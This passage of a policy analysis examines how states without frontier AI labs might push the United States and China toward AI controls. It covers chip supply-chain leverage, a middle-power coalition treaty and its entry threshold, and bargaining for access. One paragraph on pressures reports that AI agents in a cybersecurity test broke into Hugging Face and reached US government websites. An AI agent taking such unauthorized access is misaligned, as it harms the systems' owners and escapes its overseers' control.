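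Giving up access to frontier models would hurt more, and governments have already experienced some of that loss. Capacity's *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore* reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to take its latest models offline to comply with export controls. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, welcomed the recognition that such models could be dangerous but called the move "strictly nationalist". At a summit in France that month, European leaders asked the United States to share its newest models. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reported von der Leyen's argument that access to "the best AI models" was in both sides' interest.

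Three months later von der Leyen signed the call for control. The two positions are compatible, because a buyer can want a product and also want it tested. But a government that renounced frontier models would give up the same access that European leaders had asked Washington not to take away.

What these states give up could also grow with time. According to a memo described by Uppsala University (2026), mid-sized economies that adopt foreign models depend on states that could restrict the service or keep the best models for themselves. If they limit adoption, they risk falling "irreversibly behind", both economically and militarily. The memo's preferred answer is for these countries to pool their computing power, energy, talent and data and build frontier models together.

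A promise not to build such models would give up that option, and its value depends on whether the plan could work. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) argues that European and other mid-sized countries can probably assemble enough computing power to train a frontier model within a few years. It also reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Many of those researchers now work for American companies, however, and the paper says that keeping up as frontier models improve would probably take much more investment.

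European governments are acting as if the option to train frontier models is valuable. On 2 December 2026 France announced a public-private venture for "sovereign AI research" (Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026)). The next day, Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (2026) reported that European companies had agreed to work together to "win the AI race". A treaty that barred newcomers from training frontier models would block projects like these if they reached that stage.

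The wish to catch up also makes the signers' warnings less informative to American officials. Suppose American labs are 12 months ahead of a European project, and compulsory tests delay each American release by three months. The gap would be nine months until the European models were good enough to need the same tests. The signers could sincerely fear the technology and also gain from slowing its leaders. In Crawford and Sobel's model, an official who suspects this bias would take the warning less seriously, even if it were true.

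Signers could reduce that suspicion by applying the same rules to their own companies early. The EU's AI Act partly does this, since its duties depend on a model's size and abilities, not on where the developer is based. Canada could likewise require outside evaluation of Cohere's most capable models, and the Emirates could do the same for those developed in Abu Dhabi. The expense would be modest, but it would fall on companies that their own governments have paid to support.

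Norway could lose the most if the call succeeded. If strict global rules cut the value of Nvidia's shares by a fifth, a $50 billion stake would lose $10 billion, about 3,000 times Norway's yearly contribution to the imagined AI agency. Norway accepted this risk by signing, but its expected loss was small because one more signature barely changes the chance of strict global rules.

### The Paris Call and the Red Lines call

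Seven weeks after the September launch, Macron brought some of the labs into a declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November. The countries include France and Canada. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

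An older appeal, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* of September 2025, asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross. No state signed it. Its backers included ten Nobel laureates, a former president of the UN General Assembly and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to the campaign's press release. Three research organisations ran it, with 20 partners.

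| | Call for Control, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 | Red Lines call, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signers | 20 countries and the European Commission | 6 countries and 10 companies | Individuals and organisations |
| Frontier labs | None | OpenAI and Anthropic, among others | None, though some employees signed |
| United States or China | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Main request | Compulsory tests and possibly a new international institution | A shared framework for evaluation and managing risk | Enforceable limits on the most dangerous uses and behaviour |
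| Deadline | None | None | End of 2026 |

Unlike the September call, the Paris Call has signers with something to give up. A lab that lets outsiders examine an unreleased model may have to delay it and could reveal trade secrets. The companies also promised ways to shut their systems down. But the wording is softer than in the September call, which would make testing compulsory before release. The Paris Call commits companies to outside testing "where appropriate" and gives each some discretion over when that is. It sets no common limits on risk and no penalty for a company that breaks its commitments.

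Downs and colleagues would expect this trade, since a shallow rule makes it easier to recruit the parties it would constrain. OpenAI and Anthropic already published safety policies and worked with outside evaluators, so the selection effect that weakens the evidence from coal pledges applies here too. The French Centre for AI Safety, one of the three organisations behind the Red Lines call, said the Paris Call was too weak.

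As of early December 2026, governments had not agreed on any limits, with less than four weeks left before the Red Lines deadline. The scientists who signed in 2025 risked little. Those who worked for frontier labs may have risked more because they were calling for limits on their own employers, but their signatures did not commit the companies.

### How the United States and China responded

The UN Security Council discussed AI on 23 September, two days after Stubb and Støre launched their call. The United States again rejected international controls. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) contrasted this position with the view in much of the rest of the world that AI needs global governance. At a Security Council debate on AI a year earlier, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had said that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international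 bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

On 29 September, company executives signed a "morally binding" commitment at a White House lunch, and Trump signed it too. It recommends internal controls and has the companies' own boards oversee audits. Görgen (2026) notes in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the commitment gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. In the September call eight days earlier, the 20 countries had wanted nearly the opposite, with compulsory tests and independent evaluators rather than companies supervising themselves.

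China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times. The Chinese government had already proposed a global AI cooperation organisation in July 2025. A UN body would suit China because many developing countries vote with it there, and a debate about global rules puts the United States on the defensive. Supporting oversight in general also commits China to little until someone proposes inspections of Chinese labs. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) found that the two countries moved further apart on AI diplomacy in the months before the call.

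The United States and China have since talked to each other directly. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, Axios reported that month. In November, Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen and said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". Trump gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), while the Chinese account referred to keeping AI under human control.

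The phrase about human control also appears in the September call, but it is too common in AI diplomacy to be evidence of influence. Washington and Beijing had their own reasons to talk, since each fears an accident or attack involving the other's systems and could gain from its rival's restraint. A deal between the two would also exclude the 20 countries.

### What else was pushing governments to act

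Some of the pressure on states with frontier labs came from incidents involving AI agents. In July 2026 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The September call appears to refer to this attack when it mentions AI systems "exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". According to Görgen, OpenAI confirmed on 26 September that its agents had also reached websites of the US Commerce Department and the American financial regulator. This gave the White House a reason unrelated to Norway or Finland to act three days later.

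The heads of the companies also added pressure. In July the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulation. Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that all three supported independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about Washington's role. By September several company heads were calling for development to slow down. Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen reported that when Anthropic's Dario Amodei did so, OpenAI's Sam Altman gave him full support.

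These warnings helped prompt the call. Five days before the launch, Støre said governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had admitted they were losing control of their products. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reported that the warnings had led him to contact other leaders. The Finnish announcement also mentions warnings from the heads of the largest American AI companies. The break-in and the company leaders' statements could therefore have caused both the call and any later change in American or Chinese policy, even if the call had no effect on that policy.

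The demands offer a rough way to separate these causes. Three leading companies had already asked for independent testing in July, so if the United States adopts it, the 20 countries can claim little credit. The companies had wanted an American-led body, while the call proposed an institution that would grow out of the UN system. Progress towards that institution would be better evidence of the signers' influence, but the United States has shown no interest in creating it. China already supported UN oversight before the call.

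The September call's clearest effect so far has been on other governments without leading labs. The Paris Call lists it as preparatory work, alongside the Security Council meeting and three earlier agreements or summits (Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026)). France had not signed the September text, so the initiative seems to have had some standing beyond its own members. However, Macron was already active on the issue. According to Zeff and colleagues, he was discussing AI rules with Carney at about the time Støre was recruiting signers, and France had pressed the Security Council to take up the subject.

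Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns for tougher action on AI, welcomed the leaders' calls at the UN for "pacing, coordination, and capacity-building" but said that the urgency required practical solutions (*Statement: World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, 2026).

The next chance for a global AI agreement may come during Britain's upcoming presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, did not sign the call, but he said the same week that he wanted to use the presidency to broker one. The G20's members include the United States, China, the European Union and five of the countries that signed in September: Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye. The group works by consensus, so either the United States or China could block a text.

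## How states without frontier labs could put pressure on AI builders

The leaders who signed the September 2026 call for control of AI threatened no penalty if the United States and China ignored it, though a few of them could have. Labs in both countries depend on machines, chips, materials, electricity, customers and researchers from elsewhere. Some states without frontier labs therefore have a product that the other side needs, which most endorsers of the fossil fuel treaty lack.

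### What builder states need from other countries

The shares in the table are rounded estimates for about 2025.

| Input | Main holders outside the United States and China | Their position | How hard it is to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | Netherlands | ASML is the only maker | Very hard; a rival would need many years |
| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | Taiwan | About 90% of world output, nearly all by TSMC | Hard, though TSMC is expanding in Arizona |
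| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | South Korea | About 80%, from SK Hynix and Samsung | Hard for a few years, until the American company Micron could expand |
| Photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals used in chipmaking | Japan | About 90% | Hard at first, since chipmakers test new suppliers for a long time |
| Large power transformers | South Korea, Mexico and others | Imports meet about 80% of American demand | Moderately hard; there are many suppliers, but long waiting lists |
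| Data-centre sites with power | United Arab Emirates, Norway, Canada | A small share of world capacity | Fairly easy |
| Customers | European Union, Japan, Britain, India | Microsoft and Alphabet earn about half their revenue outside the United States | Partly replaceable |
| Skilled people | Many countries | Most of the most-cited AI researchers have ties outside the two builder states | Hard, but governments do not control them |

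The Netherlands was the only one of the four main chip suppliers to sign the September call. The Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns on chips. But ASML sells most of them to chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea, so a Dutch embargo aimed at American labs would hurt those two countries first. ASML also builds the machines' light source in California, which gives the US government leverage over them. An embargo would also be expensive for the Netherlands, since ASML's sales of about €33 billion in 2025 were equivalent to roughly 2.5% of Dutch economic output.

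An embargo would also work slowly. Labs would keep the chips they owned, and chipmakers would keep the machines they had installed, though they would need ASML's parts and engineers to keep them running. China has faced a partial embargo since 2019, with the Netherlands, under American pressure, refusing to let ASML sell EUV machines there. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless estimates that if American labs paused, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. China could still buy older Dutch machines and some American chips, so a complete embargo might have held it back further.

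Export controls put more pressure on buyers who can't easily go elsewhere, as two trade disputes show. In 2019 Japan tightened controls on exports of photoresists and two other chipmaking materials to South Korea. South Korean companies bought photoresist from Belgium and developed their own supply of another of the materials, and their chip factories kept running. China had more leverage in 2025 with rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, because it refines about 90% of the world's supply. In October it announced broad new export controls on them. Three weeks later it suspended the controls for a year, while the United States cut a tariff on Chinese goods and suspended an export rule that would have covered many Chinese subsidiaries.

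Washington can therefore yield to pressure from a supplier. But China asked for trade concessions, which are a much smaller sacrifice for the United States than its lead in AI, and China's economy is large enough to withstand American retaliation.

The other inputs give less leverage. A company that cannot build a data centre in Norway can build one in Texas, though it will wait longer for electricity. Customers matter more, but a boycott costs a lab less than the sales it loses if it can sell the computing time to others. If European customers pay $10 billion a year for computing time that others would buy for $8 billion, losing Europe costs the lab $2 billion a year. The lab is likely to find other buyers as long as computing power is scarce.

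A government can attract researchers but cannot withhold them from AI builders, because researchers can choose where to work. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* suggests that a group of mid-sized countries could "call home" leading researchers if it offered an inspiring vision, enough resources and an ethical way of developing AI. Many of those researchers left for pay and computing power that their home countries could not match.

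### The Conjecture and ControlAI proposal

In late 2025 two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, published the most detailed plan for combining these levers. They wanted "middle powers", states with economic weight but no frontier labs, to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. Such states cannot compete in the race to build it, and none can stop the race alone. Conjecture and ControlAI argued that without a coalition, each would have to side with a superpower and hope that the winner respected its sovereignty.

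The limits that states would accept under the plan are borrowed from other proposals. One source is the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. It would ban new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Frontier models already exceeded the upper limit by a factor of ten or more in 2025. Any collection of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility.

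Scher and colleagues put the United States and China in charge of their agreement from the beginning. Conjecture and ControlAI assume that neither will join at first, so most of their proposal concerns how to change that:

- **Export controls.** Members would stop selling AI-related hardware and software to states outside the agreement.
- **Import limits.** Members would restrict the AI services they buy from outsiders.
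- **Rising penalties.** If an outsider pursued more dangerous research, members would move together from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then to broad embargoes and finally to full economic isolation. The agreement would state in advance which breach triggered which penalty.

Members would also treat extremely dangerous AI research as an imminent armed attack, so that they could claim a right of self-defence in extreme cases.

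Unlike the September call, this agreement would require its own members to show restraint. France could not train a frontier model, Canada's Cohere would have to stay below the limit, and European businesses could lose access to American AI services. A government that accepted these terms would make its commitment more credible, because it would be giving something up.

### How the entry threshold works

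None of these duties would apply until the members accounted for at least 20% of both world GDP and world population. Until then, a state could sign without blocking any trade or giving the United States much reason to punish it.

Suppose membership would cost a country $20 billion a year in lost trade and American retaliation. If the first signer sees a 5% chance that the agreement will take effect, its expected cost is $1 billion a year. Once enough others have signed to raise the chance to 60%, the next signer's expected cost is $12 billion a year. The state whose signature would meet the 20% threshold and bring the agreement into effect faces the full $20 billion.

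Early signatures would therefore commit states to almost nothing, which would also make them easy to collect. They could still help states coordinate by showing each how many others were willing to act if enough joined. Once the agreement took effect, staying out would also become expensive. A state outside the coalition would lose part of its trade with a fifth of its potential market if members made up 20% of the world economy, and with half if they made up 50%. Conjecture and ControlAI expect the coalition to grow faster for this reason, until the United States and China each fear that the other will join and leave it isolated.

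The difficulty comes just below 20%, where each remaining candidate can wait or ask for something in return. Similarly, the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, could not take effect until developed countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had ratified it. After the United States refused, only Russia had enough emissions to reach 55%. It ratified in November 2004, six months after the European Union agreed to terms for Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization.

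### Would the September signers reach 20%?

The 20 countries that signed the September call are an obvious starting point for such a coalition, although none of them has endorsed this proposal. Their combined GDP for 2026 is $19.97 trillion, or 15.8% of the world total of $126.30 trillion, based on forecasts in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook (WEO)* (2026). UN estimates for 2023 give them about 489 million people out of 8,092 million, or 6.0%. They fail both tests and are much further from passing the population test.

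They would need another $5.3 trillion and 1.13 billion people. The table shows what different additions would do.

| Coalition | GDP (trillion dollars) | Share of world GDP | Population (millions) | Share of world population | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 September signers | 19.97 | 15.8% | 489 | 6.0% | Fails both |
| With the rest of the EU | 32.29 | 25.6% | 769 | 9.5% | Fails on population |
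| With the rest of the EU, Britain, Japan and South Korea | 42.86 | 33.9% | 1,014 | 12.5% | Fails on population |
| With India | 24.13 | 19.1% | 1,928 | 23.8% | Fails on GDP |
| With India and South Korea | 26.06 | 20.6% | 1,979 | 24.5% | Passes both |
| With Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil and Bangladesh | 25.45 | 20.2% | 1,629 | 20.1% | Passes both, narrowly |
| With China | 40.83 | 32.3% | 1,912 | 23.6% | Passes both |

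The GDP test is fairly easy to meet, since adding any two of Japan, Britain, India and France would be enough. The population test is harder because the September signers are mostly rich countries with small populations. Apart from the two builder states, only India could close the gap by joining alone. Without India, the signers would need all five of the next-largest countries, and even then a small revision to the figures could take them back below 20%.

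India would thus have the leverage that Russia had over the Kyoto Protocol. India wants more access to advanced AI, so it would probably ask for a lot in return.

China is the only state that could enable the signers to pass both tests by joining alone. Its entry would also remove one of the two targets. But eleven of the signers belong to NATO, and few of them would join China in an embargo of the United States.

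The threshold also counts the wrong things if the aim is leverage. Kyoto's rule counted emissions, which the treaty limited. The middle-power agreement would count people and income, but a few small and medium-sized countries hold the strongest means of pressure on AI. The signers and the five large developing countries could bring the agreement into force without Taiwan's factories, South Korea's memory chips or Japan's chemicals. Adding India and South Korea would at least bring in the memory chips.

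Requiring a minimum share of the chip supply chain would measure leverage more directly than requiring a minimum share of the world's population, but it would give Taiwan, South Korea and Japan a veto, and all three rely on the United States for their defence. A coalition with a fifth of humanity could also more plausibly claim to speak for the world than a group of chip suppliers.

### Would the United States give way?

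In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, the policy writer Anton Leicht sees "no way the US government lets any other country dictate" its AI policy. He argues that Washington regards control over AI development as a strategic necessity and that American politicians can easily win votes by defying foreign rules. He expects that a Democratic administration would not welcome foreign regulation of American companies either.

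He credits Conjecture and ControlAI with being honest about how much pressure their goal requires, but calls the plan an "outright impossible sell". Members would have very different politics and no easy way to back out, and each could gain a lot by defecting. He concedes that countries with a large role in chipmaking have real leverage, but says using it would be "economically suicidal".

China's success with rare earths is the best evidence against the claim that Washington never yields, but it is limited evidence because the United States gave up so little. Whether a threat works depends on how much the target would have to give up. Japan, for example, valued whaling less than the fishing rights it stood to lose. The American government may believe that advanced AI will decide which country is the most powerful, and if so, few trade losses would outweigh the value of building it.

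Conjecture and ControlAI accept this problem and treat it as a reason to act early, while superintelligence still seems distant and diplomatic and economic pressure could be enough. Once a superpower believes it is close to a decisive advantage, it may tolerate very large temporary losses, and even complete economic isolation could fail to stop it. If so, the plan depends on governments making large sacrifices before the danger is obvious, which they rarely do.

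Leicht also thinks that attempts like this backfire. American opponents of regulation can already dismiss safety rules as "European-style", and a foreign coalition that openly tried to constrain American companies would make this easier. At home, campaigners who ask a government to use its limited influence on a global goal may find that it stops listening to them on other issues. The first objection is somewhat weaker now that the heads of the leading American labs also want independent testing, but a foreign embargo might turn them against it.

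### Pressure on one member at a time

The United States could weaken the coalition by dealing with its members separately. It could threaten one with tariffs, offer another an exemption and refuse chip export licences to a third. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over a digital services tax that fell mainly on American companies. Canada, the second-largest economy among the September signers, dropped the tax two days later.

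Under the proposal, members would share the losses from retaliation. If American tariffs cost one of the 20 members $10 billion and they split the loss in proportion to GDP, Germany would pay 27%, or $2.7 billion, and Norway 3%, or $300 million. This could work for tariffs but not for defence, because money from the other members could not replace American troops and nuclear protection in Estonia.

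When critics raised this problem online, a member of the team behind the proposal admitted that the first version had not dealt with it. He suggested very heavy penalties for members that left. Such penalties would discourage members from leaving, but also make governments more reluctant to join. His main answer was that leaders would have to be deeply convinced of the danger. A government that expected superintelligence to end its country's independence would be hard to buy off with a trade deal.

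MIRI's *The Coalition* gives a similar explanation of why states would join their rivals in an agreement that requires sacrifices. It compares superintelligence to Nazi Germany, which brought the Western Allies and the Soviet Union together despite their hostility to each other. But that alliance formed after Germany had invaded or attacked its main members. The September signers are still attracting data centres and buying frontier AI, so they do not yet behave like governments that fear for their survival.

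Dependence on American models gives Washington another way to retaliate. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* warns that builder states could exploit it to steal data, impose unfavourable terms of trade or shape the values of the models others use. European governments felt the effects of this dependence in June 2026, when American export controls took Anthropic's newest models offline. In November Nordic and Baltic ministers issued a joint statement on digital sovereignty that addressed overreliance on a few providers for critical services, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026).

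A coalition that restricted American AI services would cut its own members off from services that Washington might otherwise withhold in retaliation. The damage would depend on what members could use instead. They could keep using models that anyone can download, since nobody can switch off a downloaded copy. Many of the best of these are Chinese, which would worry defence ministries. The coalition could not train its own frontier replacements without breaking its own limits. It could spare its businesses by imposing export controls first and import limits later, but it would then give up the pressure of taking customers away from American AI companies.

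### The pull of Pax Silica

The countries with the most leverage have meanwhile been moving closer to the United States. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a group of friendly countries that aims to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Britain, Israel, Singapore and Australia were early members. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in early 2026, and the Netherlands took part in the first summit. At least three members (Australia, Singapore and the Emirates) also signed the September call.

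Members of Pax Silica hope for investment and more reliable access to American technology. In return, the United States gets partners that help it depend less on China and have a reason not to disrupt American supplies. India and South Korea, the pair whose entry would take the September signers past both 20% tests, are already members. Each would risk the gains it expects from Pax Silica by joining an embargo.

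Pax Silica rests on a political declaration and does not oblige its members to sell chips to anyone. Its existence shows that American officials know how much they need these suppliers, which could give the suppliers more bargaining power. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recommends that middle powers coordinate their public purchasing, inside Pax Silica where their interests match America's and alongside it where they need independent capacity. That would build up their own industries but would not slow the frontier labs. A supplier with a larger stake in the AI boom also has more to lose by interrupting it.

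### Writing standards that others enforce

A milder view is that states without frontier labs can write standards and give them legitimacy, even if they cannot force builder states to comply. They have diplomats and technical experts, and they can claim to be less biased than Washington or Beijing. Nordic Defence Sector reported that Norway will make frontier AI safety its priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027. Liu (2026) argues in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* that middle powers can gain influence through small groups of trusted partners with complementary strengths.

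The European Union has gone furthest. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed its code of practice, which explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act, while Meta refused. Even Leicht regards the code's chapter on safety and security as a very effective way to carry out the Act. European rules can also change what American labs do at home, because companies often find it easier to apply the same procedures everywhere than to build a separate product for Europe, a pattern known as the Brussels effect.

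Under the Act, the EU can also fine developers of general-purpose models in its market up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, or $900 million for a lab with sales of $30 billion. Leicht doubts that Brussels would impose a truly burdensome rule, because the company could ask the American government to intervene. He also thinks the method works best the first time, when officials settle the details before politicians notice. By 2026 AI was far too prominent for officials to do this unnoticed. And he questions how much the European rules add to California's SB 53, which already requires large developers to publish their safety plans.

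Supporters of the 2025 Red Lines appeal argue for writing AI standards before anyone will enforce them, so that governments have a text to adopt if an AI disaster makes them want rules quickly. The whaling ban gives this argument some support, since the votes of non-whaling states created the rule that the United States then enforced. AI standards would also need an enforcer, which could be a later American government or the United States and China checking each other. The states that wrote the standards would have no control over when enforcement began.

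### Bargaining for access instead

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, has published a plan that uses many of the same levers to get more access to AI. Forethought expects American companies to develop superintelligence, which would leave other countries far behind economically and militarily. It therefore recommends that middle powers make sure the United States keeps selling them its best models, on the same commercial terms American companies get and with comparable access for their armed forces.

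Under this plan, middle powers would host data centres in return for guaranteed access, invest heavily in the labs and support American foreign policy. They would also adopt AI widely, so that the labs would lose more by cutting them off. Their strongest threat would be to turn to China if the United States refused to share frontier AI and China offered it. Japan or the Netherlands could then sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Forethought admits that this is far outside what governments currently consider acceptable.

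The same threat can be strong enough to win access to frontier AI but too weak to stop its development. Suppose an embargo would cost the United States $100 billion and American officials are sure it would happen. If granting access would cost them $10 billion in lost advantage, they are better off granting it. If stopping frontier development would cost them $500 billion, they are better off accepting the embargo. The labs would also side with the suppliers in a negotiation over access, because they want more customers.

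Forethought's plan for access also calls for middle powers to demand, in case they fall behind anyway, that American superintelligence be designed to refuse to help the United States crush them. This would be extremely difficult to verify, since Washington could retrain the system or build another one. A binding promise would require permanently handing AI a great deal of military and political power, which Forethought acknowledges Americans might find insane.

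Wide adoption makes a state a more valuable customer, but also a more dependent one. A hospital system that runs on American AI would suffer more from a cutoff than the lab would. A credible threat to supply China could also anger the US government enough to bring on the cutoff that the plan is meant to prevent.

A country could not easily seek access to frontier models and try to slow the labs down at the same time. If the Netherlands and South Korea promised a steady supply of equipment and memory in return for access, they could no longer withhold those supplies to put pressure on the labs. Forethought thinks stronger middle powers might press the United States and China to pause reckless development, and Leicht allows that countries in a position of strength could influence the frontier again. But Forethought expects their leverage to shrink as the United States pulls ahead, so governments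 that spent the next few years securing access might have little left to bargain with when they wanted a pause.
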